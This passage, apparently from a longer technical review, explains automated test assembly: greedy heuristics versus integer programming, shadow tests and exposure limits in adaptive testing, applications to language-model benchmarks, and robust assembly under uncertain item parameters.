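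Six more tests had so many item sets that only the greedy method could assemble them. Formulated for the solver, these problems had up to 140,000 variables, more than the software could handle on a personal computer. Swanson and Stocking called the greedy method's deviations on these tests reasonably small, but without exact solutions, there was no way to tell how much smaller they could have been.

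Part of the problem's size came from giving every possible subset of a passage's questions its own variable. A passage with ten questions has 1,013 such variables, even after leaving out subsets of one. The formulation with a 0-1 variable for the passage and another for each question needs 11. Balancing the number of questions between passages would take some extra variables, but far fewer than a thousand per passage.

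### Repairing a contradiction or hiding it

A greedy method always delivers a form, even when the specification contains a mistake. Huitzing and colleagues considered this a weakness because the test maker does not learn what went wrong. They planted errors in two working assembly problems from Cito, the Dutch testing institute, including a content rule whose lower bound was higher than its upper bound. The problems were a biology test with a pool of 417 items and a mathematics test with a pool of 557 items, two parallel forms of 40 items each, and 823 constraints.

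| Method | Biology: rules broken | Biology: information | Mathematics: rules broken | Mathematics: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem, before the errors | 0 | 40.1 | 0 | 310.5 |
| Solver, minimising violations only | 2 | 16.8 | 4 | 142.0 |
| Solver, violations and information in one objective | 21 | 50.3 | 93 | 358.5 |
| Greedy, violations and information together | 21 | 50.3 | 91 | 236.5 |
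| Finding and relaxing the contradiction | 2 | 38.9 | 1 | 310.5 |

The greedy forms broke many rules, mainly because the objective rewarded any gain in information that outweighed the violations it caused. The solver broke about as many when it also had to weigh information against violations. An upper bound on information, as in the ETS model, removes this incentive once the form reaches the band. The greedy search itself made the forms worse in the mathematics problem, where they had a third less information than the solver's for a similar number of broken rules.

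The last method in the table looks for a minimal contradiction, a group of rules that cannot all hold but could if any one of them were dropped. For example, a test of at most three items cannot include two on history and two on mathematics. The program relaxes one rule in such a group, checks whether the problem now has a solution, and repeats this if necessary. It took two and a half minutes for biology and ten for mathematics, compared with 16 and 70 seconds for the greedy method. Spending ten minutes to find a typing error is worthwhile when an agency will use the specification year after year.

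### Three items that defeat greedy selection

The ETS comparison mixes the effect of greedy search with the effect of messy rules. An example with a pool of three Rasch items isolates the effect of greedy search, because the only rule is that the test must contain two items. The objective is maximin, with equal targets at θ = −2 and θ = 2.

| Item | Difficulty b | Information at θ = −2 | Information at θ = 2 | Lower of the two |
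|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 0.250 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 |

Greedy selection takes the middle item first because its lower value is much higher than that of the easy or hard item. Adding the easy item then gives values of 0.355 and 0.123 at the two ability levels, and adding the hard item gives the same values in reverse, so the form's lower value is 0.123 either way. The easy and hard items together give 0.268 at both levels, so greedy selection reaches only 46% of the optimum. If the difficulties and the ability levels were −4 and 4, it would reach 7%, and the share falls towards zero as they move further apart.

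Replacing the middle item with the missing one fixes the form, and the ETS method would also need this replacement. With lower bounds of 0.26 at both levels, the method projects that the second item will supply the pool average of 0.124 at each. The expected shortfalls total 0.06 for the middle item and 0.12 for the easy one, so the middle item goes in first. The replacement phase provisionally adds the third item, then removes the middle one because doing so leaves no shortfall. The result is the best pair. Luecht and Hirsch's moving target also selects the middle item first, because it is closest to the average of 0.13 that each pick should supply.

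Greedy selection fails here because the easy and hard items are each nearly worthless alone but valuable together. The hard item raises the lower value by 0.018 when added to an empty form, and by 0.250 when added to a form that already contains the easy item. The maximin objective is therefore not submodular, since an item can never add more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it if the objective is submodular. The information at each level is submodular because it is a sum over items, but taking the minimum of two submodular functions can destroy the property, as Krause and Golovin note in their survey of submodular functions.

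### When greedy selection is safe

Greedy selection finds an optimal test if the objective is a plain sum of item values and test length is the only constraint, as in Theunissen's ranking of items at a single ability level. It is still optimal with topic quotas if each item belongs to only one topic, because it fills each quota with the best items from that topic.

Greedy selection can miss the best form once items have a second classification. Suppose a form of two items needs one algebra and one geometry question, and also one multiple-choice and one essay question. The pool has a multiple-choice algebra item with information 0.25, an algebra essay and a multiple-choice geometry item with 0.24 each, and a geometry essay with 0.05. Greedy selection takes the multiple-choice algebra item and then has to take the geometry essay, for a total of 0.30. The other two items together give 0.48.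 Real specifications have dozens of overlapping classifications, so greedy methods for them need to look ahead or replace items they have already selected.

A weaker guarantee covers submodular objectives that are also monotone, meaning that an extra item never lowers the value. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026), which applies greedy selection to whole AI benchmarks, summarises the classical results. If the only rule is a limit on the number of items, the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general. If items have different costs and the total must stay within a budget, greedily choosing items by gain per unit of cost guarantees half that fraction, provided the test maker compares the result with the best single item within the budget and keeps the better one.

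The 63% follows from a short argument. At any stage of the selection, adding all n items of the best form would raise the value at least to the optimum, since extra items do no harm. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding these items separately sum to at least the gain from adding them together, so at least one of them closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap. Greedy selection takes the item with the largest gain, so it closes at least as much. After n picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the optimum, which is 25% for two items, 36% for forty, and approaches 1/e, about 37%, for long tests.

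For two items, the guarantee would therefore be 75%, well above the 46% of the maximin example. The guarantee does apply to a simpler objective, the total information with each level's contribution capped at its target. In the first section's example of three items with a = 2 and a target of 1.4, greedy selection of two items reached 2.61 of a possible 2.80, or 93%. One level still missed its target, so a guarantee about the total does not ensure that the form is adequate at every level. The full ETS objective has no such guarantee, since an extra item can push a total over its upper bound and make the form worse.

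Capping also leads to a better greedy method for maximin problems. In *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008) developed an algorithm called Saturate. It guesses a value c for the lowest information, caps the information at every level at c, and greedily adds items until all levels reach c. If this takes too many items, it lowers c; otherwise, it raises c. With c = 0.26 and the three Rasch items, the capped total is 0.268 for either the easy or the hard item and 0.210 for the middle one, so Saturate finds the best pair without any replacement. In general, it can match the best maximin value but may need more than n items.

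*Learning-based Compressive Subsampling* (2015) uses Saturate on a problem with exactly the same form as maximin test assembly. The items are measurements of an image, chosen to capture as much as possible of the training image they capture worst. Plain greedy selection often does well in practice despite its bad worst case. *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* (2022) found plain greedy selection competitive with Saturate, and faster, in experiments on choosing people to spread a message through a network.

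### Greedy forms as a start for the solver

As solvers improved, van der Linden and Li argued in *Comment on Three-Element Item Selection Procedures for Multiple Forms Assembly* (2016) that researchers should stop developing heuristics for test assembly. Chen replied in *Should We Stop Developing Heuristics and Only Rely on Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) that a slight change to the constraints or the item pool can make a solver much slower on a problem it had handled quickly. The 35 problems that van der Linden and Li solved are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a solver will handle the next specification.

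Chen also showed that giving a solver heuristic solutions can make it faster and improve its answers. Branch and bound cannot discard many branches until it has a form made of whole items, and a greedy method supplies one within seconds. The solver then either improves on that form or proves that it is already close to the best.

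## Adaptive tests that reassemble a full form before each question

A fixed form measures best near the difficulty of its items. In the first section's example, forty Rasch items of difficulty 0 gave information of 1.8 for a person three units away, whereas forty items matched to that person would give 10. An adaptive test gets close to 10 by updating the ability estimate after each answer and then giving the unused item with the most information at the new estimate.

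This is greedy selection, but unlike the ETS method, which could still swap items in a finished form, an adaptive test cannot replace a question that the test taker has already answered. Suppose a test of three items needs two on algebra and one on geometry, and also two multiple-choice items and one essay. The pool has algebra items in both formats, but all its geometry items are essays. If an algebra essay is the most informative item, greedy selection picks it first. The test then cannot be completed, because it still needs a geometry item but has no place left for an essay. Checking each quota separately does not reveal the problem in time, because after the first question both topics and the multiple-choice quota still have room.

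As with fixed forms, greedy selection can fail to be optimal in an adaptive test when classifications overlap. Bengs, Brefeld and Kroehne showed in *Adaptive item selection under matroid constraints* (2018) that, with a single classification, a greedy rule is still optimal if it picks the most informative item that leaves a valid test possible.

### The shadow test

The solution of van der Linden and Reese (1998), in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, is to assemble a complete form before every question:

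1. A 0-1 programme assembles a full-length form that satisfies every constraint, includes all the items already given, and has as much information as possible at the current ability estimate.
2. The test gives the most informative unused item of this form.
3. The computer updates the ability estimate, returns the other unused items to the pool, and goes back to step 1.

Psychometricians call these forms shadow tests because the test taker never sees them as a whole. If θ̂ is the current estimate and n the length of the test, the programme is

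maximise Σ Iᵢ(θ̂) xᵢ

subject to the content constraints, Σ xᵢ = n, and xᵢ = 1 for every item already given

In the three-item example, every valid form consists of a geometry essay and two multiple-choice algebra items. No valid form includes the algebra essay, so the test never gives it, however informative it is.

If the programme has a solution before the first question, it has one before every later question. An answer changes the ability estimate and therefore the objective, but not the content constraints. The previous shadow test satisfies them all and already contains the item just given, so it remains a valid form. It may no longer be the most informative, but the solver can start from it. Van der Linden and Veldkamp write in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* that by 2002 an ordinary PC needed less than a second per form for pools of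 the usual size.

In a simulation with 753 items from the Law School Admission Test, van der Linden and Reese imposed 433 constraints on the selection. For tests of realistic length, the ability estimates were as efficient as without the constraints. This result depends on the pool. Where many items are nearly interchangeable, ruling one out barely reduces efficiency, but the reduction would be larger in a pool with only a few good geometry items. Each shadow test is also optimal only for the current ability estimate, which is often poor during the first few questions.

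### Four methods compared

Several alternatives to the shadow test need no solver. *A Comparison of Four Item-Selection Methods for Severely Constrained CATs* (He, Diao and Hauser, 2014) compares the shadow test with three of them on adaptive tests in which one item can count towards several constraints.

An alternative to shadow tests is the weighted deviations model from ETS, which Stocking and Swanson adapted for adaptive testing in *A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing*. It projects the finished test's total on each rule, whereas a shadow test is an actual set of items that reaches those totals.

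The maximum priority index multiplies an item's information by the unfilled share of each quota the item would help fill. If a test needs ten multiple-choice items and has given five, the information of every remaining multiple-choice item is halved. Once a quota is full, the factor is zero. In the three-item example, all factors are 1 at the start, so the index picks the algebra essay. It then picks a multiple-choice algebra item, after which every item left in the pool belongs to a full quota and has an index of zero. He and colleagues also tested two modified versions of the index that deal with this problem.

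The weighted penalty model adds a content penalty and an information penalty for each item. The content penalty runs from 0 for the item most needed to meet the quotas to 1 for the item least needed. The information penalty is −(I/I_max)², where I is the item's information and I_max is the information of the most informative available item, so that item scores −1 and an item with half as much information scores −0.25. The model also groups the items by how much they are needed to meet the quotas, and it administers the item with the lowest total penalty in the most urgent group.

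In *Heuristic Constraint Management Methods in Multidimensional Adaptive Testing* (Born and Frey, 2017), the shadow test measured more accurately and met the constraints better than three heuristics. The heuristics did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well they met lower bounds, but the weighted penalty model met the constraints overall considerably better than the other two. It also takes the most work to set up and maintain, while the priority index takes the least.

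Earlier results agree only in part. A research report for the Law School Admission Council compared the shadow test with weighted deviations on an adaptive version of the council's test. Weighted deviations broke some constraints and gave less accurate, more biased ability estimates. Cheng and Chang (2009) introduced the priority index in *The maximum priority index method for severely constrained item selection* and found that it broke fewer constraints than weighted deviations at the same precision. That advantage was not clear in the later comparison. The ranking of the heuristics seems to depend on the pool and the specification. It also varied with the number of constraints in Born and Frey's simulation of tests that measure several abilities at once, where the priority index suited a small or moderate number and the weighted penalty model suited a large number.

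Born and Frey think practitioners like the heuristics because the shadow test requires a solver and considerable knowledge of linear programming. For a small set of quotas, a heuristic may well be good enough.

### Limiting how often an item appears

Adaptive selection concentrates on a few highly informative items, as von Davier's repeated assemblies did, which creates the same security problem. Testing agencies therefore limit each item's exposure rate, the share of test takers who receive it. The exposure rates of all items add up to the length of the test. If a test gives 40 questions from a pool of 753, the average rate is 5.3%, so an agency cannot keep every item below that.

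Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, lists several methods of exposure control. The simplest, called randomesque, picks at random among the few most informative items. This spreads use across the pool but doesn't limit how often any one item is given. An item that stays among the best five for ten consecutive questions has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of being given.

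The Sympson-Hetter method of 1985 limits how often each item is given. Whenever the algorithm selects an item, a random draw decides whether the test gives it. If not, the item is removed for that person, and the next best item goes through its own draw. The agency has to find the right probability for each item by simulating the whole test repeatedly, which van der Linden and Veldkamp consider tedious.

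They moved the draw to the start of the test. For each person, a random draw decides which items are eligible, and the shadow test programme gets the constraint xᵢ = 0 for every item that is not. The program then updates the probabilities from actual use. As long as valid forms remain available, the rule is

new probability of eligibility = limit × old probability / exposure rate

with a maximum of 1. Suppose the limit is 20%, and an item that was always eligible went to half the test takers. Its new probability is 0.2 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.4. If half of the people for whom it is eligible still receive it, its exposure rate among new test takers is 20%. When the draws leave no valid form for someone, the program lifts all the eligibility constraints for that person, and later updates make up for the extra exposure. In a study with a Law School Admission Test pool, this kept the exposure rates under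 control with a negligible effect on the error of the ability estimates.

### Adaptive tests of language models

Three recent projects have applied adaptive selection to language models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, followed models during training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tested finished models with the ATLAS system. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the WILD dataset to test how well a few answers predict a model's results on unseen tasks.

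| | Fluid Benchmarking | ATLAS | WILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models for calibration | 102 | 90% of more than 3,000 | 55 of 65 in each trial |
| Items | six benchmarks, one ability scale each | five benchmarks, one ability scale each | 109,564 items from 163 tasks, several shared abilities |
| Next item | the most informative | one of the five most informative, at random | the one that most improves predictions for the target tasks, with or without a discount for cost |
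| End of the test | after a preset number of items, from 10 to 500 | when the standard error is small enough, after 30 to 500 items | after a preset number of items |
| Content quotas | none | none | none |
| Exposure limit | none | none, apart from the random choice | none |

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test because a model starts training barely able to predict words and ends it highly capable. In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, the most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end. The researchers then tested 61 to 94 saved versions from each of six real training runs. They checked whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability, and how much its scores jumped from one version to the next. To measure the jumps, they added up the size of every change in score and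 divided the total by the net change, so a curve that only rises has a value of about 1.

With ten items per benchmark, adaptive selection cut the average error in rank from 20.0 places to 10.1, and the jumpiness from 28.3 to 10.7, compared with a fixed subset based on clustering. Against a fixed subset of 143 items selected with a response model, the error in rank was practically the same, 8.6 and 8.7, but the jumpiness still fell from 17.9 to 5.5. Hofmann and colleagues likewise found that the response model makes the scores more valid and adaptive selection makes them steadier. An evaluator who only wants to rank finished models may therefore get much of the benefit from a good fixed form.

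ATLAS starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0, recalculates the standard error after each answer, and stops when it has measured the model precisely enough. Tests typically took 30 to 89 items per benchmark. On HellaSwag, ability estimates from 41 items differed by 0.157 on average from those based on all 5,600, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. Li and colleagues also found that 23 to 31% of the models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, though ten places are only a third of a per cent of a ranking of 3,000 models.

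Krumdick and colleagues gave each model a general ability and three more specific ones. An item's information is then a matrix, because the item may reveal much about one ability and nothing about another. Their selection rule, V-optimality, picks the item that most reduces uncertainty in the predictions for the target tasks. With a single ability, this means picking the most informative item. If the current variance of the ability estimate is C, an item with information I reduces that variance by C²I/(1 + CI), which increases with I. With several abilities, the rule favours items that measure the abilities on which many target questions depend.

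After 16 answers, this method predicted a new model's accuracy on 112 tasks the model had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. It outperformed a one-ability model that used Fluid Benchmarking's selection rule. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, but a preliminary check suggested that the results also apply to them.

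The number of items is a poor guide to the cost of such a test. A question about faulty tables in one of WILD's harder benchmarks costs 60 times as much to run as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore applied the gain-per-cost rule from the previous section, dividing each item's score by the average number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that the calibration models had used on it. This cut the tokens needed for an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing items only by how cheap they were did not work well.

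### What a shadow test would add

Under all three selection rules, an item's content affects whether it is chosen only through its effect on the statistics. Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS use a separate test for each benchmark, which guarantees that every benchmark is represented. But within a benchmark such as MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects, the rule may take most items from the few subjects whose questions discriminate best. Krumdick and colleagues tried spreading the items evenly over the tasks, but only as a non-adaptive baseline, and with about 64 or more items it predicted no better than a random sample.

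The discount for token use can also exclude whole kinds of item, because a question that uses 60 times as many tokens as another has to be 60 times as useful to rank as high. This is harmless when the only aim is to predict average accuracy with few tokens. An evaluation that has to cover long tasks needs a quota for them, and a shadow test could combine that quota with a fixed limit on total tokens. The shadow test's objective would need adjusting for WILD, because V-optimality is not a sum over items. Two items that give information about the same ability are worth less together than the sum of their separate scores. The programme could use the current scores as weights and recalculate them after every answer.

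ATLAS's stopping rule would also have to change. A shadow test guarantees the quotas only for a complete form, so a test that stops after 30 of 50 planned items may still lack several subjects. An evaluator could require the first 30 items to meet the quotas and then add items only in batches that keep the proportions. *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations* (2025) combined shadow tests with variable length for human test takers. Selecting items purely by information gave a root mean squared error of 0.204, and four alternative rules gave 0.210 or 0.211, so selecting for other priorities reduced precision very little there.

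Ending a test with an unfilled quota is less serious for models than for people, since the evaluator can ask a few more questions and pay for the extra tokens. A heuristic may therefore be enough for simple quotas. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* describes a package that includes one such heuristic, the weighted penalty model.

Exposure limits matter mainly for private items, because developers can already see public benchmarks. Each time an evaluator runs a private item on a company's servers, that company has a chance to record it. An evaluator could set a separate limit for each developer, because ten tests of one company's models reveal more to that company than ten tests spread across ten companies.

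### When every model should get the same items

A fixed form is better for comparing two AI models directly. Suppose each model answers half of 100 randomly drawn questions correctly. If they received different questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 7.1 percentage points. If they received the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, it is 5.0 points, because some of the error from drawing easy or hard questions is the same for both models. Adaptive tests avoid this error by correcting for item difficulty, but the comparison then depends on the response model. If certain items are unusually easy for a new kind of AI model, an adaptive test may give those items to only one of the two models being compared.

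People can also read and discuss a fixed form before anyone uses it. This matters in schools, where teachers need to know the questions to use the results. Bengs, Kroehne and Brefeld (2021), in *Simultaneous Constrained Adaptive Item Selection*, therefore select items for a whole group at once and limit the number of different items the group receives. The same approach would suit a panel of experts who must check every question behind a published comparison of models.

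Running time can also rule out full adaptation. An evaluator can run a fixed set of 40 two-hour agent tasks in parallel and finish in two hours, while a test that waits for each result before choosing the next task takes 80 hours. Running the tasks in parallel batches of ten and reassembling the form between batches would take eight hours and allow three adjustments.

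## Assembly when item parameters are uncertain

The solvers, greedy rules and adaptive tests described so far all treat item parameters as exact, although every calibration leaves some error in them. These errors do not cancel out over a form of 40 items, as they would in a random selection, because an optimiser picks the items that look most informative, and some items look that way only because of chance errors in their parameters.

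### Why the best-looking items disappoint

Suppose that every item in a large pool has a true information of 0.25 at the ability of interest, and that calibration estimates each value with a standard deviation of 0.05. An error of about 0.1 in a discrimination of 1 is enough to produce this spread. The tenth of the pool with the highest estimates then has an average estimate of 0.34, because the top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A form of ten such items appears to have information of about 3.4 but really has 2.5, so its standard error is 0.63 rather than the 0.54 the test maker expects.

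The overstatement depends on how selective the test maker can be. The average estimate is 0.29 for the half of the pool with the highest estimates and 0.38 for the top hundredth.

Selection still helps when items really differ. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the selected ten-item form has predicted information of 3.7 and true information of 3.1. A random form would have 2.5, and the best form chosen with exact parameters would have 3.4. Choosing the wrong items therefore loses about 8% of the information in the best form, while the predicted information is 20% too high.

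*Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) describes a similar experiment with 100 simulated copies of one item. The copies differed only by estimation error, with a standard error of 0.05 on a discrimination of 1.4. Choosing the ten most informative copies overstated the information by 20%.

Errors in discrimination are the most harmful because an item's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination. An error in difficulty mainly shifts the ability level at which the item is most informative. Veldkamp, Matteucci and de Jong (2012), in *Uncertainties in the item parameter estimates and robust automated test assembly*, found that allowing for uncertain discriminations lowered the forms' information by 20 to 37%, while uncertain difficulties hardly changed the forms or their information.

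Van der Linden and Glas (2000) demonstrated the problem for adaptive tests in a simulation. Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable because they pick only one item from the whole pool at each step. The errors also make the test itself less accurate. Veldkamp and Verschoor ran a simulation with 300 items and standard errors of 0.1 in discrimination and 0.3 in difficulty. Ability estimates from 20-item tests had errors 6 to 17% larger than with exact parameters.

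### Safety margins

The most cautious remedy, which Soyster proposed for linear programmes in general in 1973, replaces every uncertain number with its worst plausible value. Since it is very unlikely that all the items are at their worst together, de Jong, Steenkamp and Veldkamp (2009) subtracted only one standard deviation sᵢ from each item's estimated information. The maximin constraint becomes

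Σ (Iᵢ(θₖ) − sᵢ) xᵢ ≥ z at every chosen level θₖ

This is still an ordinary 0-1 programme, so existing solvers can handle it. Veldkamp and colleagues applied the same idea to a pool of 253 number-series items, calibrated on 3,000 people who answered 20 items each, or about 240 answers per item. The 20-item forms shared 80 to 95% of their items with forms assembled in the usual way. In a second pool, which 41,500 people had answered, the margin lowered the information by 5% and the solver chose the same items. A margin changes the selection only if some items have much larger errors than others, because when all errors are alike it lowers every item's value without changing the ranking.

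The right size for the margin is hard to guess. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum, so the error in the total for 40 items has a standard deviation of only 6.3s, while this method subtracts 40s. That is far too much for a form whose items weren't selected for their estimates. Yet in the example with ten identical-looking winners, it would lower the prediction only from 3.4 to 2.9, still above the true 2.5.

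Bertsimas and Sim's method assumes that at most Γ items have seriously overestimated information, and subtracts a margin only for the Γ selected items with the largest margins. This requires solving Γ + 1 programmes instead of one.

The evidence for such margins in adaptive tests is weak. In the 300-item simulation, where calibration errors were fairly large, lowering the pool's information values reduced the extra error from 6–17% to 5–9%. Veldkamp and Verschoor also tried several remedies on a very precisely calibrated pool. There, the ordinary 20-question test had a root mean squared error of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the method with Γ, 0.84 for exposure limits (which also hold back overestimated items), and 0.88 for Soyster's worst case.

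### Chance constraints

Spaccapanico Proietti (2020), in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Test Assembly*, replaced the margin per item with a probability for the whole form:

maximise z

subject to P(Σ Iᵢ(θₖ) xᵢ ≥ z) ≥ 1 − α for every form and every chosen level θₖ

With α = 0.05, z is a value that the form's information should exceed with 95% probability. To estimate this probability, the analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original test takers, with replacement, and recalibrates the whole pool. Repeating this 500 times, a procedure known as a bootstrap, gives 500 values for each item. Summing the values of a form's items within each repetition gives 500 values for the form, and the 25th lowest is its score. Because each repetition recalibrates all the items together, the method preserves any correlation between their errors.

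Counting how many of the 500 values exceed z is not a linear operation, so the thesis uses simulated annealing instead of a solver. This search fills the forms greedily and then makes random changes to them. At first it accepts some changes that make the forms worse, which helps it escape mediocre forms, but it accepts fewer of these as it goes on. Like the ETS method, it penalizes broken rules.

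In a simulation with 250 items, the resulting forms had 5% quantiles about 2 to 3% higher than forms the commercial solver CPLEX assembled from point estimates. Part of that advantage came from the search, since annealing also beat CPLEX on the ordinary maximin objective in most cases. The clearest comparison is the one case where CPLEX did better on that objective, scoring 11.32 against 11.26 for annealing. Even in that case, annealing produced forms with a higher 5% quantile than the CPLEX forms when it maximised the quantile instead, 11.03 against 10.84.

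A quantile computed from the estimates does not measure how informative the forms really are. Spaccapanico Proietti, Matteucci and colleagues (2024), in *Chance-Constrained Automated Test Assembly*, checked this in a second simulation, where they knew the true parameters. The table gives the results for 1,200 test takers, with 200 to 400 answers per item. Each form has 38 to 40 items, and the first column shows the minimum number of the 250 items that the forms must use.

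| Specification | Items needed | Error of prediction, point estimates | Error, chance constraint (α = 0.05) | Error, minus one standard deviation | True information, point estimates | True information, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 forms, each item in up to 4 | 95 | +22% | +17% | −16% | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| 10 forms, each item in up to 2 | 190 | +12% | +7% | −24% | 10.6 | 10.5 |
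| 20 forms, each item in up to 4 | 190 | +12% | +6% | −25% | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| 25 forms, each item in up to 4 | 238 | +7% | +1% | −28% | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The overstatement is larger when the solver can leave out more of the pool, as the example of identical items would suggest. With 6,000 test takers, the overstatement fell to between 0.6 and 4%.

The chance constraint improved the predictions much more than it improved the forms. In the first three rows, its forms had slightly less true information than those based on point estimates. They had more in the last row, but the gap was just as large with 6,000 test takers, so it probably comes from the search method rather than the treatment of uncertainty. The model with Γ = 40 also produced forms of similar quality, but it found no solution within 500 seconds for the two largest problems.

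Even the chance constraint overstated the information by 17% in the first row, although its predictions are supposed to be too high only 5% of the time. The bootstrap resamples the same test takers whose answers made some items look too good, so its 500 values centre on the inflated estimates. In the ten-item example, the 5% quantile would be about 3.1, still well above 2.5. To get a trustworthy figure, a test maker can recalibrate the chosen items on new test takers, whose answers did not influence the selection.

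### Trying out uncertain items

A safety margin makes the solver avoid uncertain items, so nobody answers them and they stay uncertain. This is a problem for an agency that keeps adding new items, whose parameters are at first only roughly estimated. Von Davier therefore treats assembly as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and has to balance using the option that looks best so far against trying others. Each option is a complete form, and its reward is the form's information.

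Her example has about 10⁶⁸ valid forms of 40 items, too many to keep track of. But information adds up over items, so the program can choose separately within each of 15 cells, formed by five topics and three bands of difficulty:

1. Shortlist eight items per cell, using a score that rewards information, uncertainty and newness and penalises past use.
2. List the sets of shortlisted items that fill the cell's quota, at most 70, and discard those that would break the rule on average difficulty.
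3. For each set, draw a random number from a normal distribution. Its mean is the set's estimated information, and its spread reflects the uncertainty of the item parameters.
4. Put the set with the highest draw into the form.

A set of uncertain items sometimes gets a very high draw and enters the form. The answers then improve the estimates, and if the items prove poor, the program uses them less. The spread of the draws has to include uncertainty about discrimination, because for new items uncertainty about difficulty alone accounts for only 12% of the variance, and a program that left out the rest would hardly explore.

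The simulation ran for 500 rounds with 500 test takers each, in five scenarios that differed in how many new items arrived and whether difficulties drifted. The table shows averages across all five scenarios, except for calibration, which is averaged only over the scenarios with new items. The concentration index is 0 when all items are used equally and approaches 1 when only a few are used.

| Method | Information relative to random forms | Concentration of use | Average fall in standard error of new items' difficulty |
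|---|---|---|---|
| Random within quotas | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.318 |
| Random, with exposure limit | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.318 |
| Random, favouring informative items, with exposure limit | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.177 |
| 0-1 programme | 2.8 | 0.92 | 0.039 |
| Bandit | 2.9 | 0.93 | 0.072 |
| Bandit, with exposure limit | 2.8 | 0.93 | 0.053 |

The bandit calibrated new items almost twice as well as the 0-1 programme with no loss of information, but random forms calibrated them more than four times better than the bandit. The shortlists limit how much the bandit can explore, because an item outside the best eight in its cell cannot enter a form. The fifteen shortlists hold 120 items in total, and about that many items got practically all the use. An agency could instead reserve a few places in every form for randomly chosen new items and fill the rest with a 0-1 programme.

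Von Davier does not say whether the information figures come from true or estimated parameters. If they come from estimates, selection will have inflated the figures for the 0-1 programme and the bandits. The simulation also assumes 250,000 test takers, whose responses gradually correct the bandits' mistakes, but AI evaluators have far fewer models to test.

### Benchmarks calibrated on a dozen models

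For an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, N test takers give a standard error of about 2.6/√N for the discrimination if their abilities are known and follow a standard normal distribution. Reaching the error of 0.1 in the ten-item example would therefore take about 700 test takers. The 48 models in the MMLU-Pro data give a standard error of 0.38 at best. With errors of that size, if all items in a pool were identical, the tenth with the highest estimated information would appear to provide about 0.70 each, nearly three times the true 0.25. Analysts can reduce this exaggeration by pulling all the estimated discriminations towards a common value, but this also shrinks the differences used to select items.

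*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) covers 12 models and 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. A neural network had already estimated each model's ability and each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and ceiling. Mandujano Reyes added a Laplace approximation, which represents the uncertainty about an estimate as a normal distribution around it, and then averaged each item's information over its plausible difficulties.

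Averaging makes the selection depend less on an exact match between difficulty and ability. For example, suppose an item with a = 2 is equally likely to have a difficulty one unit below its estimate, at the estimate, or one unit above it. Averaging lowers the item's information from 1.00 to 0.61 if the estimate equals the model's ability, but raises it from 0.010 to 0.027 if the estimate is three units above the ability. In the benchmark data, 44% of the items had practically no information at the median ability when point estimates were used, and none did after averaging.

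Mandujano Reyes tested whether a small subset of items could reproduce the ranking of the 12 models on all items, and ranked the models on each subset both by accuracy and by re-estimated ability. Kendall's τ measures how closely a subset's ranking agrees with the ranking on all items, and is 1 when the two are identical.

| Items in subset | Accuracy: point estimates | Accuracy: averaged | Ability: point estimates | Ability: averaged |
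|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Averaging did better in all eight comparisons with 100 or more items and worse in both comparisons with 50. With 12 models there are 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.87 means about four pairs are in the wrong order, and a τ of 0.66 means about eleven are. The differences are sizeable, but neither criterion reliably beat a random subset.

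The ranking that the subsets were meant to reproduce was very uncertain, with only 2 of the 66 pairs of models differing in ability with a probability above 95%. The same network supplied both the ranking and the item parameters, so a subset can score well by reproducing the network's errors.

The method also doesn't account for error in the discrimination estimates, which is the main cause of overestimated information. When Mandujano Reyes treated discrimination and difficulty as uncertain together, the predicted probabilities no longer matched the observed answers well, so the final version fixes every discrimination at its point estimate. Items with overestimated discrimination therefore keep their advantage in selection.

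### Similarities learned from 18 models

Some methods for shortening benchmarks use item parameters to find similar questions, so that one can stand in for several. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such similarities are, using 18 models and about 61,000 questions from 35 benchmarks. They used the models' right and wrong answers to learn an embedding, or list of numbers, for each question, so that questions with similar response patterns were close together. They did this three times, leaving out a different six models each time.

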